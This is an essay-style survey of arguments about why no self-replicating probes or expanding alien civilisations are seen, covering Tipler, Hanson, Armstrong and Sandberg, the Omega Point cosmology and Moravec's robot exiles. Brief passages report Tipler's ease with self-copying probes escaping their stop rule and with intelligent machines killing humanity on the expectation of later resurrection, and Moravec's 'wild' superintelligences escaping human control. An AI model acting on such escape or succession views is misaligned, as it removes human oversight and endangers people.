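Even the slowest of these crossings takes only about a fortieth of the galaxy's age. A nuclear probe able to brake at its target would have cost about a year of US economic output, nearly all of it for fuel. To reduce the cost, Tipler proposed that the first probe travel slowly and carry the plans for a fast one, which it would build and fuel at the other star. He estimated that three slow probes, enough to allow for failures, would cost three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

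He then used the absence of probes to estimate how rare civilisations are. About 10¹¹ stars are old enough for a civilisation to have arisen beside them and reached us by now. None has, so the chance per star can hardly be more than one in 10¹¹, which makes ours the only civilisation. He added that anyone who wanted contact would have good reason to send probes. A radio astronomer who hears nothing never knows whether the frequency was wrong, whereas a probe reports on every system it visits and can make itself noticed, if all else fails by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long into orbit.

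The argument assumes that intelligent species expand and that we would have noticed if they had reached the solar system. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still assumes that a species will inevitably leave its planet and never stop expanding. By then he believed this expansion led to what he called the Omega Point. He expected visitors to produce waste heat and fill the asteroid belt with debris, but a single dormant probe the size of a house could easily escape notice there. Robert Freitas, who had himself designed a self-copying probe, called the reasoning a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). The argument had already affected policy in 1981, when Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in getting Congress to cut off the money for NASA's search for alien signals.

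### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan, the best-known advocate of that search, and his fellow astronomer William Newman had already proposed in 1981 that interstellar settlement might be very slow. In their model, a civilisation with no population growth spreads from star to star much as a gas diffuses. In 1983 they replied to Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. As Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts, they thought self-copying probes were too much like viruses for anyone sensible to build, because the probes would endanger their makers and every species in their path. Sagan and Newman also expected aggressive civilisations to destroy themselves once they had the weapons to do so. They thought only peaceful civilisations would last long enough to settle the galaxy, and that these would be the least inclined to take it over.

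One fear about self-copying probes is that they would never stop copying. Starting from a single 500-tonne machine, they would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after about 117 doublings. To prevent this, the makers would have to build in a rule to stop, and every copy would have to inherit that rule intact. In a population of 10¹¹ probes, a fault that occurs once in a billion copies would occur about a hundred times, and a probe that had lost the rule would leave more descendants than one that had kept it.

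Tipler had anticipated this objection in 1980. He suggested that the makers could build the rule so deeply into the program that a copy without it would not work. That deals with accidental damage, but not with a rule that was badly written. The makers could also have the probes found colonies, which would hunt down any that escaped. Finally, he suggested that the makers might not mind an escape. An escaped machine would be an intelligent being made of metal instead of flesh, and a civilisation that had outgrown racism would recognise it as an heir with the same right to freedom. This is an early and unusually relaxed statement of machine succession.

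The greater difficulty for Sagan and Newman is that their reply has to hold everywhere. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* restates Hart and Tipler's point that one civilisation deciding to launch is enough. Every civilisation, and every faction able to build a probe, must therefore be cautious. If probes do tend to multiply out of control, a single launch anywhere in the galaxy in the past few billion years should have left it visibly depleted. The danger is a reason not to build probes, but it also makes it more significant that we see none.

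*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) concluded that the debate had produced no clear winner. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, but a conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, sides with Tipler because humans are already working on 3D printers that could make whole robots from extraterrestrial material. It argues that if we are that close to self-copying machines, others should have built them before us.

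### Hanson's race for empty stars

Both sides relied on guesses about what advanced beings would want. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to derive their behaviour instead. His colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Each colony chooses how long to develop its site, how fast and how far its seeds fly, and how well to armour them. Launching early saves time, but waiting gives the colony more resources and so more or better seeds.

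Let R(s) be the resources available after a stay of s years, C the cost of a seed and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. A colony then has

G = R(s) / (C × A)

surviving offspring. One generation covers a distance x in a time T = s + x/v, where v is the speed of the seeds. (Hanson also allows for the time a seed needs to stop.) The colonists at the very front are those whose choices make x/T as large as possible while G stays at 1 or more. If G were above 1, a lineage would have offspring to spare. Some of its members could give up that surplus for longer flights or shorter stays, pull ahead and become the new front. This goes on until no surplus is left, and on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another.

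To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half fail every 100 light-years. A colony can launch 4 seeds after 50 years, 64 after 100, or 256 after 200.

| Stay at each site | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Time per generation | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4 | 200 light-years | 450 years | 0.444 |
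| 100 years | 64 | 600 light-years | 1,300 years | 0.462 |
| 200 years | 256 | 800 light-years | 1,800 years | 0.444 |

Leaving early and leaving late both slow a lineage's spread. After a million years, the lineage that stays 100 years is about 17,000 light-years ahead of the other two. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because the probes at the front are the ones that got there first, and their descendants inherit the behavior that got them there.

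Competition at the frontier also explains why colonies would burn through their resources. Suppose a colony uses half its resources to live well and launches 32 seeds instead of 64. One seed survives at 500 light-years, the average speed drops to 0.455 of the speed of light, and after a million years the colony's descendants are 7,000 light-years behind the front. Armour, however, can be worth using even if it takes far more resources per seed. If doubling the protection halves the rate of loss, 8 armoured seeds are as effective as 64 plain ones over 600 light-years, so each can use up to eight times the resources. On Hanson's figures, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are as effective as a trillion plain ones.

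Hanson compared the result to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry skip anything that takes long to yield benefits, such as collecting all of a star's light or mining the star itself. Those who fall behind still have the frontier's preferences and rush to catch up. A wave of colonists might therefore have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking empty, with the odd untouched system like ours. If so, there should be a wall of activity in the distance and, closer to home, rubbish and a shortage of whatever supports fast growth, but nobody has found these. Rivals at the frontier of Moravec's expanding cyberspace also compete for matter, but the region behind them fills up with thought instead of looking empty.

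The result depends on several assumptions:

- Colonists differ in what they want, or their wants can change, and each colony acts on its own.
- Whoever lands first owns the site, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one.
- The wave has passed through many generations before it meets another.
- Technology has stopped improving, and the space between the oases is much the same everywhere.

Central control would break the first two. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) argued that only unified control over the universe can replace evolution in the long run. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He also admitted in the original paper that slower waves could follow the first and use the resources it had left behind. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent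 of the first's speed, would still reach about half as much space.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in March 1998 that the pressure for speed applies only at the borders, so the interior of a large region might stay almost untouched. Hanson doubted that it would stay so for long, but agreed that someone would have to work out a model. The invented numbers above give Dai some support, since the colony that spends half of its wealth on other things loses the lead but is only 1.5 per cent slower. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) applies this point to two neighbouring civilisations, one that fills its star systems with happy lives and another, the Locusts, that cares only about expanding. The post argues that spreading happiness to the stars is only slightly harder than just spreading. Hanson's selection effect is therefore much less useful for predicting who ends up with most of the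 territory than for predicting who leads the expansion.

His paper never settled the question among astronomers. In March 1999 it was awaiting revision for the journal *Icarus*, and fourteen years later it was still circulating as a preprint.

### Every reachable galaxy at once

Hanson's colonists move from one site to the next, much as settlers did on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, instead asked whether a civilisation with a single star could send a probe to every galaxy in the reachable universe in one mass launch. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so a distant galaxy mainly takes longer to reach than a near one.

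The energy comes from the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into mirrors that orbit the Sun and beam back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors are one-third efficient, a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, half the planet is usable, and turning rock into a working collector takes five years. Because each batch of collectors powers the construction of a larger one, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

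The payload is a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence. This figure is based on an analogy with an acorn, which weighs as little as a gram and builds a large structure from soil, air and sunlight. Fixed launchers at home, such as magnetic guns, accelerate the probe, but it must carry a rocket to brake. Braking fuel makes up most of the launch mass because the amount needed grows exponentially with speed. After arriving, the machine needs about two generations of copies to reach every star in its new galaxy.

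| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch energy, as time on the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The six hours of the title are the worst case in the table and already allow for losses in the collectors and launchers. If the machine has to weigh 500 tonnes, like the probe Freitas designed in 1980, the launches need as much energy as the Sun produces in about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

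Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. Halve the effective exhaust speed of the fission rocket, and the launch mass climbs from about 31 tonnes to 31 million. The dust is just as unforgiving. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, and the number of probes needed for one to survive is

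exp(d × A × ρ),

where d is the distance, A the cross-section of the probe and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they rounded up to 40. With ten times as much dust it would be 31 to the tenth power, or nearly 10¹⁵ probes for each galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg conceded that it would then be hard to get beyond the small group of galaxies around our own. Shields might help, and so might braking against a galaxy's magnetic field, but they left both out of the calculation. The 30-gram machine is at least as uncertain, since nothing like it exists outside biology.

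Other civilisations could use the same scheme if it works for us. Even at half the speed of light, civilisations in 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago. Sagan and Newman's universal restraint would have to hold for all of these civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is implausible, because some groups will want to spread and others to escape. Rulers might then fill the universe with "police probes" to stop them, and a civilisation with no wish to expand might expand anyway for fear that another will get there first.

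Their scheme also removes Hanson's assumption that there are many generations for selection to act on. Only about two generations separate the original launch from the last colony, so the founders' values could survive the expansion, and so could the resources. But *Space races* notes that the mass launch is not designed for speed, so rivals within the launching civilisation might still choose other strategies.

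### Grabby aliens

In 2021 Hanson returned to the problem with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They start from the date we appeared. Suppose life must pass through n "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation, each so unlikely that it never happens on most planets. The chance of completing all of them by time t then grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small, dim stars last for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after today. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this would put us among the first one per cent of civilisations.

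Hanson and his colleagues explain our early arrival by a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising inside it. Civilisations like ours must therefore appear early, before grabby ones fill the universe. The model has three parameters. Hanson and his colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the overall rate at which grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as typical of theirs. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. Light from one a billion light-years away arrives a billion years before its ships if these travel at half the speed of light, but only 110 million years before them at nine tenths. Fast expanders are therefore rarely visible before they arrive, so seeing none suggests that grabby civilisations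 expand fast.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Because most of the civilisations that could have reached us haven't appeared yet, their absence is less puzzling than Armstrong and Sandberg's work had made it seem.

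The 2021 model conflicts with Hanson's 1998 model, in which colonists burn the best resources and move on, leaving a quiet region where young life can grow up. In the 2021 model, they stay and keep everyone else out. If the earlier model is right, expansion sets no deadline for young life to appear and cannot explain why we are early. The estimates also depend on treating humanity as typical, which is a disputed way to reason from a single example.

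In 2025, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps. They proposed that humans appeared when they did because the Earth's surface and atmosphere, above all the oxygen level, had only recently become suitable for complex animals. A step that looks unique in the fossil record may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. They were not testing the grabby aliens model, but their argument weakens it because the model takes its steep power law from the hard steps. Without that law, we may not be early, so the deadline would not be needed to explain our timing. Intelligent life would probably also be more common, which again raises the question of why none has reached us.

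If the model is right, even the luckiest civilisation gets less than one per cent of the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg counted as within reach. Anyone making a later version of the astronomical value argument has to choose between these figures.

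## Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson had found that life in a closed universe can think only a finite amount before the collapse kills it. Frank Tipler, a specialist in general relativity, told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that Dyson's paper made him wonder whether life could also last for ever in a universe that ends in a final crunch. He decided that it could, provided that life takes over the whole universe and that the collapse ends, in a precise mathematical sense, in a single point. He called this the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

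Tipler set out the theory in 1986, in the paper *Cosmological Limits on Computation* and in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, a book he wrote with John Barrow. In the paper, he treats living things as computers and considers in which universes a computer could run forever. In the book, he and Barrow propose a "final anthropic principle", under which intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics and pseudoscience, suggested in the New York Review of Books that a better name would be the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. Gardner was mocking the principle more than arguing against it, but Barrow and Tipler had no physical law that guarantees survival.

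In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) went much further and argued that theology is a branch of physics. He wrote that he had started as a convinced atheist and was as surprised as the reader to find himself predicting God, Heaven and the resurrection of the dead.

### The conditions for endless life

Tipler defines life as information processing, so life lasts forever if some kind of computer does. He sets three conditions for this. Processing must continue along at least one path through space and time until time ends. The total amount of processing within reach of that path must be infinite, which makes life endless in subjective time even if time itself ends. The amount of stored information must also grow without limit, because a mind with a finite memory would eventually repeat itself.

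Tipler thought endless repetition would make life pointless. The philosopher John Leslie disagreed in a 1995 review for the London Review of Books. He argued that a repeated pleasure is exactly as good as it was before, since anyone who found it duller the second time would not be having the same experience. Leslie still thought endless progress would be better.

To work out which universes meet these conditions, Tipler used the mathematician Roger Penrose's description of the end of time. In this description, each observer who survives to the end has a set of events from which a signal could ever have reached them, and two observers with the same set arrive at the same final point. In a closed universe that shrinks evenly, observers arrive at different points because everyone eventually loses contact with everyone else, however close together they are. Even the two halves of a brain could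 no longer exchange signals. If there are no event horizons, signals can pass between any two places infinitely many times, all the sets are identical, and the end of time is one point.

The theory therefore needs the following:

- The universe is closed. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler cites a theorem that only a spatially closed universe can be free of event horizons.
- No event horizons form during the collapse.
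- Life spreads through the whole universe. If it tried to control only part of it, horizons would form and trap it in a region that shrinks faster than the rest.
- Life processes and stores information without limit.

Tipler accepted Dyson's energy calculation for some universes that expand forever. But he objected that the thinking region would have to keep growing, and that the expansion of the universe would stretch signals crossing the region until sending them took more energy than was available.

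### How life steers the collapse

In Tipler's scenario, self-copying probes and their descendants colonise the universe by about the time it reaches its greatest size, some 10¹⁸ years from now. The stars have long been dead by then. In Anders Sandberg's summary, *The Tiplerian Scenario*, much of civilisation has run out of energy and is hibernating. The universe then begins to collapse, which supplies energy again.

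The collapse supplies usable energy only if it is uneven. If the universe shrinks along one axis and keeps its size along the other two, radiation travelling along the shrinking axis gets hotter, while radiation travelling in the other directions does not. A heat engine can run on this temperature difference. The ratio of the temperatures equals the ratio of the sizes, and when it reaches 70, an ideal engine turns almost 99 per cent of the heat it takes from the hot side into work. The energy ultimately comes from the gravitational collapse, so the supply has no upper limit.

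Uneven collapse also removes horizons, one direction at a time. By the time the universe has shrunk by a factor of about 70 along one axis, light has had time to travel all the way round it in that direction. Horizons remain in the other two directions, so the universe must become rounder again, then collapse along the second axis, and later along the third. If it repeats this cycle infinitely many times, no horizons are left. The physicist Charles Misner had proposed such a series for the early universe, to explain why it has the same temperature everywhere. He gave up the idea because a universe left to itself almost never goes from one extreme collapse to another, and usually shrinks in all directions at once.

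Tipler answers that life will steer the universe's collapse. The collapse is chaotic, so tiny changes have enormous effects later, and life can choose the direction of the next collapse with a very small push. In *From 2100 to the End of Time*, an essay for general readers, he compares this to a fighter jet that is designed to be unstable so that a computer can throw it into a turn with little effort.

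Leslie pointed out that to steer by chaos, life would need a precise record of the past, but much of that record was scrambled long ago, for instance whenever light scattered. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath wrote in a letter to the same magazine that predicting a chaotic system forever takes infinitely precise data and an infinite calculation. Tipler's engineers can correct the course as they go instead of predicting the whole future at once, but they still need to measure and move matter across the entire universe more and more quickly. Tipler offers no design for doing this.

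### Infinite thought in a finite time

By the Landauer limit, a power P allows at most P/(kθ ln 2) bit erasures per second, where θ is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature rises towards infinity as the universe collapses, so each erasure takes more and more energy. The total number of erasures can be infinite only if the integral of P/θ from now until the end of the universe is infinite. According to Tipler, the energy of the uneven collapse grows fast enough to allow this.

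Thought must then speed up as the end approaches. The gentlest power law that works is a rate proportional to 1/(T − t). The number of thoughts between a starting time t₀ and t is then

N = C ∫ dt′/(T − t′) = C ln[(T − t₀)/(T − t)],

where C is a constant. As t approaches T, the fraction inside the logarithm grows without limit, and so does N. Suppose a mind has one thought per second when a year remains. It has about 73 million thoughts by the time a tenth of a year is left, another 73 million by the time a hundredth is left, and 73 million more for every further factor of ten. There are infinitely many such factors before the end, so the mind never has a last thought.

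A logarithm grows very slowly, however. Known physics is not reliable for times shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. If our mind stopped thinking when that much time was left, it would have had only as many thoughts as it could have in 117 years at one per second. A rate proportional to 1/(T − t)², which rises more steeply, would give more than 10⁵⁸ thoughts by the same moment, but that is still finite, and eternal life would require infinitely many. Tipler told Horgan that almost all the computation will happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the theory relies on his claim that classical physics still works there.

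It also requires that something can think at these temperatures. The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the book for *Nature* and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". His main physical objection was that the rising heat would break up molecules, then atoms and then nuclei, so that nothing could store or process complex information. Tipler had proposed that, before this happened, life would move its memory from matter into waves that travel round the universe and are contained by it. Sandberg calls this just a guess.

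### Raising the dead

According to Tipler, a person is a program that runs on a brain, and a perfect simulation of a person is that person. The medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas had asked how God could resurrect a cannibal, all of whose atoms belong to other people. This is no problem for Tipler, because a person's identity depends on the pattern and not on the atoms. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in an object of human size and mass to about 10⁴⁵ bytes, so that much memory is enough to simulate anyone perfectly. Simulating the entire visible universe takes 10¹²³ bytes. A civilisation whose memory grows without limit will eventually have far more than either simulation needs.

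Tipler hoped that light from the past would still carry much of the data needed for the resurrection. If the records are incomplete, the civilisation can simulate every visible universe consistent with what it knows. Covering all possible variants would take 10 to the power 10¹²³ bytes, a negligible amount compared with infinite storage. In Sandberg's summary, the resurrection takes place between 10 to the power −10¹⁰ and 10 to the power −10¹²³ seconds before the end, intervals far shorter than the Planck time.

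Tipler suggests that our descendants might resurrect us because they need to reconstruct the past to steer the universe's collapse, because they enjoy it, or because they want to make up for our suffering. The resurrected would wake with their old faults and then improve, some after long persuasion, which he calls purgatory.

The promise of resurrection also changes how Tipler views machine succession. He expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2030 and to do most of the colonising, either as artificial minds or as uploaded humans. When Horgan asked whether such machines might destroy us, Tipler replied that they could but that he wasn't worried. He argued that they would know they could bring us back, so they would regard killing everyone as "putting us on ice" and would be morally obliged to thaw us out later. This reassurance depends entirely on the resurrection, so anyone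 who doubts it should find his answer alarming.

The philosopher Graham Oppy does doubt it. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, he argues that a perfect simulation of a person is only a representation, since a computer can represent flesh and blood without containing any. This will not convince anyone who believes, as Tipler does, that a mind is a pattern. Oppy's other objection doesn't depend on whether a mind is a pattern. He thinks a future person is me only if the right kind of causal connection links us, and no such connection exists if a machine produces that person while working through every possible human being. Such a machine could also produce one copy of me for each minute of my life, and it is hard to say which of them I should expect to become.

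### Why Tipler calls it God

In Tipler's theory, as life approaches the Omega Point, it fills the universe, controls all its energy and stores information without limit. He equates these with omnipresence, omnipotence and omniscience. He calls the Omega Point transcendent because it lies on the boundary of space and time, not inside them, and immanent because it corresponds to the complete collection of events in the universe. Light from every moment of history converges there, so in his account it experiences all of history at once. He considers it a person because a computer of that size could easily run a program able to hold a conversation.

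Oppy considers this wordplay. He says a point can't be a person, and the God of Judaism and Christianity created the universe and keeps it in existence. He also finds a mathematical mistake in the comparison. Stored information may grow towards infinity as the end approaches, but that doesn't make the end point infinite, since it isn't part of space and time and stores nothing.

The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was more welcoming. He had argued for years that theology must be about the same universe as physics, and that God acts on the world from its future. Tipler's theory suited both ideas because in it the universe's final state determines what must happen earlier. Oppy attributed Pannenberg's enthusiasm to confusion. The resemblance gives a theologian at most a reason to hope that the physics is right.

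### From a postulate to a claimed proof

In 1994 Tipler assumed that life survives until the end of time and worked out what the universe must then be like. Near the end of the book he admits that he doesn't yet believe in the Omega Point and that the only evidence for it is its beauty. Since then he has come to regard survival as a consequence of known physical laws. His argument runs as follows:

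1. Quantum mechanics never destroys information, a rule that physicists call unitarity.
2. Black holes slowly evaporate, and one that evaporated completely would destroy the information inside it. The universe must therefore end before this happens, within about 10⁶⁴ years.
3. To end, the universe must collapse, and so it must be closed.
4. If a collapsing universe had event horizons, the Bekenstein bound would force its entropy towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. There are therefore no horizons, and the universe ends in an Omega Point.
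5. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable if nobody guides it, so life must be there to guide it.

Most specialists now expect the information in an evaporating black hole to come out with the radiation. Stephen Hawking, who first proposed that the information is destroyed, gave up that view in 2004. If the information does come out, the universe doesn't have to end for it to be preserved.

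Ellis and David Coule attacked the argument about entropy. They said that as a universe shrinks to nothing, the Bekenstein bound also forces the amount of stored information to zero, which rules out endless thought. In *Genesis*, Tipler replied that their form of the bound applies only when the information sits in one part of the universe. If it applied to the whole universe, he argued, the collapse would break the second law long before reaching the energies at which known physics fails. His reply shows that the second law, the bound and event horizons can't all hold throughout the collapse, but it doesn't show that the horizons are what must be absent.

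The last step of the argument is the weakest. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, Tipler acknowledges a result that closed universes with a single final point are a vanishingly small fraction of all closed universes. When an argument leads to something infinitely improbable, the usual response is to doubt one of its premises rather than conclude that someone will bring it about. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler, Graber and colleagues built a mathematical model of such a universe, in which information eventually escapes from the black holes. The model shows that relativity permits an Omega Point, but it doesn't show that our universe will reach one.

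The physicist David Deutsch reached the theory by a different argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He took it as a principle of physics that someone could build a universal computer, able to simulate any physically possible environment. A computer with limited memory or time can't do this, and omega-point universes were the only known ones without those limits. Deutsch therefore accepted the cosmology as the best available theory until something refuted it, but he rejected much of the theology. His argument depends on how literally one takes the principle, because a computer can be universal in the ordinary sense if someone could always add more memory. The supernova results came in 1998, and Clément Vidal concludes in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) that they refute the theory's core assumption that the universe will collapse.

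### The predictions and their fate

The book lists six testable predictions, and the fourth contains two particle masses. (Physicists measure these in GeV, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.)

| Prediction of 1994 | Result |
|---|---|
| The universe is closed, with a density only a few parts in a million above critical | Undecided: measurements reach only a few parts in a thousand |
| Time ends in a single point | No known test |
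| The number of possible particle states grows without limit as energy rises, but no faster than the cube of the energy | Out of reach of any accelerator |
| The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV | Right: about 173 GeV |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of 220 ± 20 GeV | Wrong: about 125 GeV |
| The Hubble constant is at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | Wrong: about 67 to 73 |
| Density variations in the early universe were equally strong on all scales, and the resulting ripples in the microwave background are below a stated limit | Nearly right: the ripples are small enough, but the variations are slightly stronger on large scales |

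The figures for density and the Hubble constant come from the steering mechanism. For a signal to go round the universe once in each direction, the universe must shrink by a factor of 70 three times over before it gets too hot for molecules, at around its present size or somewhat below it. It therefore has to grow to at least 70³, or 343,000, times its present size. A closed universe filled with matter, with a density Ω times critical, reaches a greatest size of Ω/(Ω − 1) times the present one, so Ω − 1 can't be more than about three parts in a million. The age of such a universe is two thirds of the inverse of the Hubble constant. A Hubble constant of 45 gives 14.5 billion years, but 67 gives 9.7 billion, less than the age of the oldest stars. The real universe is older than that because its expansion sped up.

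Tipler derived the particle masses from the plan to store memory in waves. To set up the waves, life must slow the collapse for a while. He thought it could do this by weakening the Higgs field, which fills all of space and normally cancels the repulsion of a cosmological constant. The plan works best if the Higgs boson is as heavy as the standard theory of particles allows, which also fixes the mass of the top quark.

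The successful top-quark prediction was fairly safe, since experiments had already narrowed the mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV, and Tipler's range covered nearly two fifths of that interval. The prediction about the ripples was even safer, because a satellite had measured them two years before the book came out. His prediction of the Higgs boson's mass, which was off by 95 GeV, was a much better test, because nobody had seen the particle and its mass could have been almost anything over a wide range.

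### Tipler's main mistake

Tipler blames a different error. He told Horgan that his theory had always needed a period of acceleration, but he had put it in the universe's contracting phase instead of the expanding one. He called this "the worst mistake of my life", because he could otherwise have predicted the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. To make the contraction accelerate, he had assumed an unusual link between the Higgs field and gravity, which he now considers nonsense. He had also used that link to derive the particle masses.

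Tipler now claims that life will reverse the acceleration of the universe's expansion. In papers from the 2000s he traced the acceleration to the surplus of matter over antimatter. He argued that as spacefaring machines turn ordinary matter into energy to drive their rockets, the surplus will shrink, the cosmological constant will lose its effect, and gravity will eventually pull everything back together. Nobody has observed matter being converted in this way. The machines would also have to work on a cosmic scale, but under the present acceleration they can never reach galaxies beyond the event horizon. To test another part of the theory, Tipler used money from the investor Peter Thiel to build an instrument that checks whether the microwave background consists mainly of a field other than ordinary light. He says it detects the expected signal every time. Even if he is right, the result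 would be evidence about the beginning of the universe, not about whether life can make it collapse.

### New models of a collapsing universe

Since 2025, hints that dark energy is weakening have made the collapse of the universe a respectable subject again, though the hints remain in dispute. The cosmologist George Efstathiou tells Schilling that he is more confident that the DESI team has misread its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result from July 2026 shifted some of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

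*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of a collapse. Its model combines a negative cosmological constant, which pulls space together, with the field of a hypothetical, extremely light particle called an axion. For now, the field's energy outweighs the constant and accelerates the expansion. As the field loses energy, the constant begins to dominate. With the best-fit values, the expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in about 20 billion, at an age of 33.3 billion years. However, the data allow a wide range of values and are also consistent with a positive constant and no axion.

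Other models give similar results. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find a 93.8 per cent preference, within one model, for dark energy becoming negative in the future, which may end in collapse. In the model in *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026), dark energy turns into dark matter, and the outcome depends on how strongly the two interact. The universe expands for ever at a strength of 0.724 but collapses at 0.728, so measurements would have to be extremely precise to tell the two futures apart.

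Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, makes an argument similar to Tipler's about black holes. He conjectures that the universe ends before even its smallest black hole has evaporated far enough for the information paradox to arise. He gives the example of a universe that lasts 35 billion years, while known black holes would need at least 10⁶⁷ years. But life plays no part in his conjecture, and he expects the collapse to destroy everything.

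A collapse would restore only one of the things Tipler needs, as the forecast by Luu and colleagues shows:

| | Tipler's requirement | Luu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of space | Closed | Flat, by assumption |
| Greatest size, compared with today | At least 343,000 times | 1.69 times |
| Time until the collapse begins | About 10¹⁸ years | 11 billion years |
| Hubble constant | At most 45 | 67.5 |
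| Collapse | Uneven, with life in control | The same in all directions |

Life would not have time to fill such a universe. A light signal sent today would reach only places now within about 15 billion light-years before the end, according to a rough integration of the universe's expansion and collapse. That is slightly less than under constant dark energy, so the event horizon would still exist.

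The collapse would also be harder to steer. In its last stage, the energy of the moving axion field outweighs everything else. Vladimir Belinskii and Isaak Khalatnikov showed in 1973 that such a field stops the chaotic changes of direction after a finite number, and the universe then shrinks along all its axes until the end. Tipler's engineers would need those changes to continue for ever, both to remove the horizons and to keep collecting energy.

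## Moravec's Exes: how superintelligence leaves Earth

Tipler took it for granted that machines would leave Earth and never stop expanding. Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) explains how taxes, bankruptcy and a law about who counts as human might lead them to leave. Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040 and then to run whole companies without human staff. Taxes on those companies would pay everyone a pension from birth. He expected the departure from Earth to begin once this economy existed, and to happen mainly from 2100 onward.

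The text was a draft chapter of a book that was published five years later. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* gives the book's title as *The Age of Mind* and lists Bantam as the publisher, with publication expected in early 1994. Easton (1997) recalls in *Moravec's Mind Age* that Bantam cancelled it. In *H. Moravec update (II)*, Moravec mentions a lot of rewriting, much of it to cover recent progress in AI. Oxford University Press published the book in late 1998 as *Robot*, usually dated 1999.

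Moravec seems to have left the exit from Earth largely unchanged when he rewrote his 1993 draft for the book. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes a sentence from the book about how diverse life after biology will be, and the draft has almost the same sentence. In 1993 Moravec called Earth tame and the space frontier wild. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he instead calls superintelligences "tame" if they look after people and "wild" if they have escaped human control. He also added a last chapter in which physical law loses its importance. Burch (1998), in *Moravec's "Robot"*, recommended the book but had misgivings about its highly speculative final third.

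### The bargain of exile

Moravec would let people on Earth make themselves healthier, stronger, cleverer, better-looking and longer-lived, as long as they stayed within broad human bounds. He worried about those who wanted more. Robot companies would have the law built into their motives, but humans have no such safeguard, so a person who became a robot able to extend itself without limit could be very dangerous. Under a ban, some people would make the change in secret, and he foresaw ugly confrontations when others found out. But without restrictions, these transformed humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

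His compromise was to let anyone exceed the limits on condition that they leave. The emigrant gives up:

- legal standing as a human being
- the protection of the corporate police
- the pension
- the vote
- the right to live on Earth

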